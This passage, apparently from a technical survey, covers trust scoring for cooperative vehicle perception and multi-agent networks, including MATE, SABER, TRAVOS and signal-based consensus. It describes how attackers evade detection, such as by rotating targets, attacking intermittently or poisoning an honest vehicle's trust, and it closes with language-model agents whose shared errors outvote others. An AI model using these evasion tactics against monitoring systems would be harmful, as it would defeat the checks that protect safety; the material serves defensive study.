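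In each frame, the method splits the vehicles into two groups and checks each group's combined view against the earlier frame. Every vehicle in a group that passes gets a good mark. If k vehicles are malicious, a random group contains none of them with a probability of about 1/2^k, so the share of good marks indicates how many attackers there are. For example, a share of a quarter suggests two attackers. The method then flags the vehicles with the fewest good marks as suspects.

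The method designed by Yu and colleagues needs only about 2.5 checks per frame however many vehicles take part, and it restored detection precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack. But it was designed for attackers that try to corrupt as much of the scene as possible. It relies on a gap in similarity between 80% and 30%, and an attacker that hides one object in twenty would change the similarity far less than that.

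### Heavier penalties and missing parts

MATE already gives extra weight to evidence against an agent, so an operator might hope to catch single lies by increasing that weight. SABER's developers tried doubling and quadrupling it, again with shared object lists and a single target:

| Extra weight in MATE | Hidden object: caught | Hidden object: honest agents flagged | Invented object: caught | Invented object: honest agents flagged |
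|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.22% | 14.53% | 11.36% | 10.13% |
| Doubled | 99.79% | 22.58% | 23.05% | 18.86% |
| Quadrupled | 99.79% | 30.99% | 35.55% | 31.99% |

For invented objects, the two rates rise almost together, so the heavier penalty lowers everyone's score without separating attackers from honest agents.

The researchers also removed parts of SABER one at a time to see which ones mattered:

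| Version of SABER | Hidden object: caught | Hidden object: honest agents flagged | Invented object: caught | Invented object: honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.29% | 3.48% | 100% | 5.59% |
| One shared score per agent in the second stage | 69.38% | 2.03% | 74.96% | 5.28% |
| Reference includes the agent itself | 5.54% | 0.56% | 0% | 0% |
| No extra multiplier λ | 11.35% | 0.56% | 0% | 0% |

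Separate scores are the paper's central idea, but removing them did the least damage. A version with one shared score still caught about seven in ten attackers, whereas letting the agent contribute to its own reference made the system almost useless. The shared score still worked partly because it received evidence only from combinations that had failed SABER's screening, which had already kept out most of the unrelated true reports.

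All four versions used the cut-off of 0.1, which exaggerates some of the differences. A version that scores every agent higher will catch fewer attackers at a fixed cut-off, even if it ranks the agents just as well. The researchers therefore gave each version its own cut-off and required it to catch at least 90% of attackers of both kinds. The complete system then flagged fewer honest agents than any of the reduced ones. This is better evidence that separate scores help, although much of SABER's advantage over MATE seems to come from the reference.

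### Short attacks and moving targets

SABER's main weakness is that it needs time. The researchers varied the length of the attack, and with one target and shared object lists the systems caught these shares of attackers:

| Length of attack | Hidden object: MATE | Hidden object: SABER | Invented object: MATE | Invented object: SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 frames | 99.52% | 75.34% | 19.52% | 1.24% |
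| 7 frames | 99.66% | 88.74% | 14.17% | 26.59% |
| 10 frames | 97.22% | 90.29% | 11.36% | 100% |
| 20 frames | 88.71% | 93.22% | 14.17% | 98.41% |

MATE caught fewer attackers when they hid an object for 20 frames than when they hid it for 5. This supports the claim that longer observation does not always improve a pooled score. SABER improved with time, but its false alarms also rose, from 3.07% to 6.76% for hidden objects.

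The 1.24% for a five-frame invention understates how well the scores separated attackers from honest agents. The separation was already 0.948, because the attackers' scores had fallen relative to the others, but they hadn't yet reached 0.1. A higher cut-off would have caught many of them, but would also have raised some false alarms. The developers don't promise to detect attacks of only one or two frames, since the screening may not have started an examination by then.

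An attacker who knows this could keep changing targets. With the illustrative limit of four omissions in a row, it could hide one car for three frames, then another for three, and no agent-object pair would ever reach the second stage. MATE's general score would still count these omissions, but nine true reports for each omission would dilute them as before. This attack would be less effective, because a tracking program that waits 60 frames before dropping an object would ignore a gap of three. It could still do harm if a car had to react within those three frames.

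No attacker in the tests tried this. The researchers fixed the attacker, its targets and the attacked frames before running any defence, and the attackers didn't react to their own scores. The cases also made detection by other agents easier, because each invented object was in clear view of at least two honest vehicles and no attacker escaped a check by declaring that it couldn't see the spot. A new 30-frame window began every ten frames, so many of the 688 cases share footage and together provide less independent evidence than 688 separate cases would.

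### Making an honest vehicle look like a liar

A system that reacts strongly to a disagreement about one object can punish an honest agent when somebody else caused the disagreement. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, a few months before the same four researchers published SABER. They designed physical objects that lidar detects from most directions but not from directly behind. One consists of two parallel boards with a gap between them. From the side it looks like a car, but from behind most of the laser beams pass through the gap. An attacker tows the object in front of the victim, which honestly reports nothing while the vehicles around it report a car.

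The attacker doesn't need to compromise any vehicle or send false messages. In simulated scenes of ten frames, MATE flagged the victim 12.93% of the time when the object was an ordinary car and 87.76% of the time when it was a car with a reshaped rear. When the object's lidar returns were inserted into recordings of real traffic, the rate rose from 27.78% to 55.16%. The researchers also built full-size versions of two of their designs and scanned them on a closed road with a real lidar. A standard detection program missed both from behind but found them from the side.

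One disputed object was enough to ruin a pooled score, which seems to contradict the dilution argument. The number of objects probably explains the difference. MATE's default in this experiment was five objects, so there were only about four agreements for each disagreement. With so few agreements, the extra weight on negative evidence could be enough to ruin the score. Liu and colleagues also found that additional objects provide agreements that offset isolated errors, although they create more opportunities for disagreement.

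They describe a general dilemma in which the defences that detect a small lie are mostly the ones that an attacker can use against an honest vehicle. ROBOSAC rarely excluded the victim, for the same reason that it rarely catches a single lie. They didn't test SABER against these objects, but it would probably be vulnerable. The disagreement is close to the vehicles, lasts for many frames and has the support of several honest witnesses, which is the pattern that SABER is designed to detect. The lowest score would then cap the victim's trust, however accurate the rest of its reports were.

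In the recordings of real traffic, noise sometimes broke the link between an object in one frame and the same object in the next. This interrupted MATE's evidence about the towed object and added unrelated disagreements, so MATE flagged more than a quarter of the chosen vehicles even when the object was an ordinary car. SABER depends even more on following an object from frame to frame, because it opens a new record whenever the system classifies an object as new. An attacker's lies about one pedestrian could then be split across several records, each too short to trigger an examination. SABER's own tests used only simulated scenes.

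As a partial remedy, Liu and colleagues propose that each vehicle run the same consistency check on its own data before sharing them. The vehicle marks any doubtful area of its view as uncertain, and the system leaves that area out of the trust calculation. This reduced the share of simulated scenes in which MATE flagged the victim of the reshaped car from 87.76% to 28.57%. A compromised vehicle could also mark an area as uncertain to avoid a penalty. The system would then ignore its reports about that area, so the vehicle couldn't insert a false object there, but it could leave out a real one without losing trust.

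## What the reports are checked against

The reference for a consistency report usually comes from other agents. If most of those agents are wrong, an agent that is right gets bad reports, and every method so far would count those reports against it.

### Three liars among five

Suppose five sensors watch the same stretch of road, and the system checks each report against whatever at least three of the five report. Each sensor has produced 98 consistent reports so far. Sensors A and B are honest, but an attacker controls C, D and E and now makes all three report the same nonexistent cars. From then on, the system counts every report from C, D and E as consistent and every report from A and B as inconsistent.

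The table shows how soon each method, with the settings from earlier examples, would flag the two honest sensors.

| Method | Bad reports before the system flags A and B |
|---|---|
| Full count | 24 |
| CUSUM with a limit of 8 | 3 |
| Forgetting, r = 0.9 | 2 |
| Two-state hidden Markov model | 2 |
| Run lengths with a 1% hazard rate | 1 |

At one report every five seconds, the system stops trusting A and B after two minutes with the full count, and after 5 to 15 seconds with the other methods. A better model of change only makes this error happen sooner, because a sudden run of bad reports looks like a takeover of A and B. Once the system ignores A and B, the liars supply the whole reference and can report anything they like.

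MATE's graded values would make the first step smaller. If all five sensors have a trust score of 0.8, an invented car gets Beta(3.4, 2.6) and a score of 0.57 after one frame. The liars' reports then count as 57% consistent and the honest ones as 43%. But even this small difference lowers the weight of A and B in the next frame, which raises the car's score further.

No scoring rule can identify the liars from the lists alone. A and B report one thing and C, D and E report another, and the lists would be the same if A and B were lying instead. A remedy has to add something from outside the lists, even if only an assumption about how many agents are honest.

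Attackers also need a majority only among the agents that can see a particular spot, not across the whole network. If 20% of vehicles are malicious and their positions are random, three observers of a spot will include at least two malicious ones about 10% of the time. With five observers, the chance of a malicious majority is still about 6%.

### Ignoring the odd ones out

In 2004 Andrew Whitby, Audun Jøsang and Jadwiga Indulska extended the Beta Reputation System with a filter that assumes most raters are honest. The filter pools all ratings of a seller into an overall score and builds a separate Beta distribution from each rater's ratings. It drops a rater if the overall score falls in the extreme tail of that rater's distribution, such as the outer 1% on either side. It then recalculates the overall score and checks the remaining raters again.

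Suppose five raters have each had ten dealings with a seller who is 90% reliable. The honest raters report nine good outcomes and one bad one, and the liars report the reverse.

| Raters | Score without the filter | Raters the filter drops | Score with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 honest, 2 lying | 0.58 | the 2 liars | 0.88 |
| 2 honest, 3 lying | 0.42 | the 2 honest raters | 0.13 |

With two liars, the filter brings the score close to the truth. With three, it turns a poor estimate into a much worse one.

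Dishonest reports can outnumber honest ones even when liars are rare. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of an agent that no adviser has dealt with. Honest advisers have nothing to report about it, so the only opinions come from agents with a reason to lie.

### Judging advisers by what happened next

TRAVOS checks reports against the truster's own later experience instead of against the majority. The truster is the agent deciding whom to rely on, and an adviser is any agent that passes on its counts. Suppose an adviser reports nine good dealings with a seller and one bad one, which gives a score of 0.83. TRAVOS divides the range of scores into five bins, and this score falls in the top one, from 0.8 to 1. The truster looks up every earlier time this adviser gave an opinion in that bin, and counts how many of its own dealings went well afterwards. These counts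 give a new Beta distribution. The share of that distribution between 0.8 and 1 is the adviser's estimated accuracy, ρ.

The truster then moves the adviser's opinion towards the flat prior. If the opinion has mean m and standard deviation σ, the adjusted values are

mean = 0.5 + ρ·(m − 0.5)

standard deviation = 0.289 + ρ·(σ − 0.289)

Finally, the truster converts these back into counts and adds them to its own.

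| Truster's dealings after similar advice | Accuracy ρ | What "9 good, 1 bad" counts as |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.20 | 0.63 good, 0.25 bad |
| 9 of 10 went well | 0.68 | 3.71 good, 0.78 bad |
| 1 of 10 went well | about one in a million | practically nothing |

The adjustment also stops advisers from gaining influence by exaggerating their experience. If the adviser in the second row claimed 900 good dealings and 100 bad ones, the claim would count as only about 15 dealings.

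Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with the Beta Reputation System and its majority filter in a simulated market. A buyer with no prior experience used the opinions of 20 advisers to estimate the reliability of 101 sellers, whose true reliabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Accurate advisers passed on their true counts, noisy advisers added random errors, and liars reported one minus the true score.

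When half or all of the advisers lied, TRAVOS had an average error no larger than the majority filter's, and its error shrank as the buyer gained experience with the advisers. The filter didn't improve, because it doesn't take earlier advice into account. When all 20 advisers lied, both systems did worse than a buyer who assumed that every seller was 50% reliable, although TRAVOS did less badly. The majority filter had a small advantage when all the advisers were noisy and the buyer had fewer than ten past dealings with each, because the random errors averaged out around the truth and dropping the outliers made sense.

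In another test, half the advisers lied and the buyer also had some direct experience of the sellers. After only ten dealings with each adviser, the buyer's estimates were temporarily worse when it added the advisers' opinions than when it used its own experience alone. With twenty dealings, the problem disappeared. Liu also notes that TRAVOS needs a long shared history with each adviser.

This method also needs outcomes that the truster can see for itself. A buyer finds out whether the goods arrive, but a car at the intersection might have to drive through the spot where a sensor reported an obstacle to check whether the report was correct.

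TRAVOS also assumes that behaviour doesn't change, so an adviser can exploit its record just as a seller can. After 98 correct favourable opinions, an adviser could give about two dozen false ones before its estimated accuracy fell below one half. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the "trust in history" method, also score advisers by later outcomes but discount old evidence. They give more weight to confident advice, so an adviser who wrongly reports 100 bad dealings loses about four times as much trust as one who wrongly reports only one.

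### Counting a disagreement twice

Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015) prove in *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations* that dropping opinions because they disagree with the rest is a mistake even without collusion, when an unusual opinion is more likely to be false. Endogenous discounting judges an opinion by how well it fits with other opinions or with the truster's own experience, while exogenous discounting uses separate evidence about the source, such as its past accuracy.

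The example divides a seller's possible reliability into ten equal bins. Each adviser names the correct bin half the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. By Bayes' theorem, an opinion multiplies the odds of the bin it names against any other bin by nine. The filter rejects an opinion if the truster currently gives the bin it names a probability below 5%.

Suppose the seller belongs in bin 8, but the first two advisers both name bin 1. Bin 1 now has a probability of 90%, and every other bin has about 1%. If three more advisers name bin 8, a truster who uses all five opinions gives bin 8 a probability of 89%. A truster who uses the filter rejects all three and still gives bin 1 a probability of 90%. This truster will also reject every later opinion for bin 8 and accept any further mistaken opinion for bin 1.

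The filter is wrong because Bayesian updating already accounts for the chance that an unusual opinion is false. After two opinions for bin 1, a single opinion for bin 8 only lowers the probability of bin 1 from 90% to 83%, because the new adviser is probably mistaken. Dropping the opinion as well counts the same disagreement twice. Muller and colleagues prove that when advisers act independently, a truster can evaluate each opinion separately and then multiply the results, correcting for the prior. The order of the opinions then makes no difference, whereas under the filter it can affect which ones are kept.

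In the model, the first two opinions agree on a wrong bin in one case in 36, and the filter's error then grows exponentially with the number of further opinions. The practical harm was smaller. In 10,000 simulated decisions about whether to deal with a seller, trusters usually made the same choice with or without the filter. Those with the filter earned less than those without it, but clearly more than those who ignored advice.

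The proof doesn't cover collusion, because the opinions of colluding advisers aren't independent. One part of it still holds, which is that a truster should never dismiss warnings just because its own dealings went well. For comparisons between advisers, Muller and colleagues offer an argument instead of a proof. Colluders can look like the mainstream by giving matching opinions, so the filter becomes less effective as the group grows. They recommend clustering methods that search for coalitions.

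They also list TRAVOS among the systems that make this mistake, which seems mostly unfair. TRAVOS judges an adviser by how accurate its earlier opinions were, and Teacy and colleagues therefore describe the method as exogenous. The criticism may apply when those opinions concerned the same seller, because the truster's own experience of that seller would then reduce the weight of advice about it.

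### Observers the operator can vouch for

A strong prior for inspected sensors, such as the earlier Beta(40,2), helps only for a while. Suppose A and B start with this prior, while C, D and E start at Beta(1,1). If each sensor's vote is proportional to its trust score, A and B together have 1.90 votes and the other three have 1.50. After one consistent report from each sensor, the totals are 1.91 and 2.00, which gives the three lying sensors a majority.

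Weighting votes by α, the count of good reports, would delay this until the 78th report, or for six and a half minutes. Either way, the other agents can eventually reach the same weight. For lasting protection, the system would have to trust an inspected sensor over any number of others wherever that sensor has a clear view. But an attacker who took over the inspected sensor would then control the reference.

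*A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) adds hidden observers to a system for connected vehicles. These are trusted agents that measure the traffic and listen to the others' messages but send nothing unless they detect misbehaviour. They are expensive, so there can only be a few, but an attacker never knows whether one is nearby. If hidden observers covered a tenth of all locations, an attacker who struck at random would have a 48% chance of avoiding them in all of its first seven attacks and a 10% chance of avoiding them in all of its first 22.

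Their system otherwise relies on a majority of the agents present. It groups agents with similar reports, takes the largest group as the reference, and flags any agent whose report differs from it by more than a set amount. Groups are sized by number of agents, not reputation, so several newcomers can overrule one established agent that has turned bad. In the five-sensor example, the same rule would let the three liars overrule A and B. A central broker, which the researchers assume to be honest, knows each vehicle's true identity and can stop one attacker from posing as three.

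In a test of collusion at an intersection, two vehicles falsified a position measurement to discredit a roadside unit. A third vehicle was approaching, so the agents were split two against two, and the broker broke the tie by comparing their reports of the third vehicle's position. With suitable thresholds, the system caught both attackers about 70% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 6% to 12% of cases. The attackers didn't know about the third vehicle. They were also never in the majority, so the test gives little evidence of how the system would perform if three of five agents lied.

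### Evidence from radio signals

In networks of robots, the radio signal that carries a message can provide evidence about the sender. For example, if one robot pretends to be several, the signals for all of them arrive from the same direction. This evidence is independent of what the messages say, as Ballotta and Yemini (2024) emphasise in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-Based Resilient Consensus*, so lying robots can't change it by agreeing with one another.

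They study robots that try to agree on a number, such as a common speed, by repeatedly averaging their own value with their neighbours' values. Each message comes with a trust observation between 0 and 1, based on its signal. The main assumption is that these observations average more than 0.5 for honest robots and less than 0.5 for malicious ones. A robot adds up the amounts by which a neighbour's observations exceed or fall short of 0.5, and trusts the neighbour while the total is at least zero. If the average is a distance E from 0.5, the probability of misjudging the neighbour after n observations is at most

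e^(−2E²n)

With E = 0.2, it is below 1% after 58 observations. The formula doesn't depend on the number of liars, so in principle the method works even if most robots are malicious.

An attacker can still get around a fixed threshold by attacking only part of the time. Suppose a robot's observations average 0.7 when it behaves and 0.3 when it attacks. If it attacks in 30% of steps, its average is 0.58, and its neighbours will trust it indefinitely. This on-off attack on physical evidence works for any attack rate below one half.

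Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, compare neighbours with one another instead of with a fixed value. Each robot adds up the observations for every neighbour, finds the neighbour with the highest total, and rejects any whose total is too far below it. After n observations, the permitted gap is roughly

√(n · ln n)

Random differences between honest robots grow more slowly than this. The gap for a robot that attacks at a constant rate grows in proportion to n, so it eventually exceeds the limit however low the rate is. With averages of 0.7 and 0.3, the typical gap between an attacker and an honest neighbour passes the limit after these numbers of observations:

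| Share of steps with an attack | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 19 |
| 50% | 120 |
| 30% | 420 |
| 10% | 5,400 |

Akgün and colleagues prove that, from some point on, each honest robot will classify all its neighbours correctly, provided that attacks are frequent enough. The proof allows attackers to time their attacks based on their own past attacks, and their attack rate can fall towards zero as long as it falls slowly. The proof does not cover an attacker whose rate falls as 1/√n. Such an attacker would make about 200 attacks in 10,000 steps and end up about 80 points behind an honest robot, within the permitted gap of about 300.

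Their simulations had 20 honest robots and 30 malicious ones. The honest robots came close to agreement by step 200 in every scenario, but not on the value they would have reached without the attackers. Attackers that took longer to detect tended to shift the result further, because their false values had already entered the averages. Akgün and colleagues have the robots collect observations for a while before they start averaging. Ballotta and Yemini instead have each robot give extra weight to its own starting value and reduce that weight as its judgement of its neighbours becomes more reliable.

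Both systems assume that an attack leaves a trace in the signal, which is plausible for a false identity or location. But a roadside sensor that reports a nonexistent pedestrian, using its real identity and from its correct location, would probably send a normal signal. Radio evidence could prevent one attacker from posing as three sensors at the intersection, but it couldn't show which of three real sensors was sending false reports about the street.

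### Honest agents that make the same mistake

A majority can also be wrong even when every sensor reports honestly. Suppose each of the five sensors is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. But if C, D and E run the same software and always make the same mistakes, those three always form a majority, so the majority is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single sensor.

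The scores are misleading too, because all five sensors are equally accurate. C, D and E always agree with the majority, so their scores approach 1. A and B each agree with it only when they and the other three are all right or all wrong, about 82% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.8, ordinary bad luck could get A or B flagged. Leaving the agent under test out of its own reference, as SABER does, doesn't fully solve this, because when C, D or E is tested, the two sensors that share its faults are still in the reference.

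Müller and colleagues count dependent agreements for less. They note that repeated successful cooperation within the same group of agents isn't independent evidence, and they divide each agreement into an independent part and a dependent part. The system adds up the independent parts but averages the dependent ones. If λ is the dependent share, k agreements count as

k·(1−λ) + λ

With λ = 0.8, ten agreements count as 2.8. An operator could apply the same formula to votes. The three sensors with shared software would then have 1.4 votes in total, so A and B could outvote them when both disagree with them. For any λ above 0.5, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time instead of 90%.

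λ is hard to choose, and Müller and colleagues treat it as given. It can't be inferred from how often two sensors agree, because accurate sensors agree often even when they are independent. An operator would have to check the sensors' errors against the truth, or use what is known about them, such as a shared manufacturer or software version. Colluders would try to hide any such connection. Dependence can also arise when advisers repeat what they have heard, so Wang and colleagues add up second-hand evidence only if it reached the truster by paths that don't overlap.

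Errors that persist within one agent can be just as damaging. In a simulation of traffic across Cologne, Müller and colleagues' system, at one setting, detected a misbehaving vehicle in about 45% of checks and wrongly flagged an honest one in about 10%. They calculated that excluding a vehicle once all three reports in a batch were flagged would remove 76% of misbehaving vehicles and 1.5% of honest ones within 45 reports. This assumes that successive errors are independent. If an honest vehicle's errors instead always lasted a whole batch, the same rule would exclude 79% of honest vehicles.

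Language-model agents could have the same problem when several run on one model. Suppose ten agents debate a question, as in *MiniRep*, and seven are copies of a model that gives the same wrong answer to 10% of questions. The seven can outvote the other three on those questions without malice or communication. If agents earned reputation by agreeing with the group's answer, the copies would gain it from their shared mistakes, and an agent that gave the right answer would lose it. Using a separate model as the judge, as Ye and Steinhardt do for accusations, would help only to the extent that the judge makes different mistakes.
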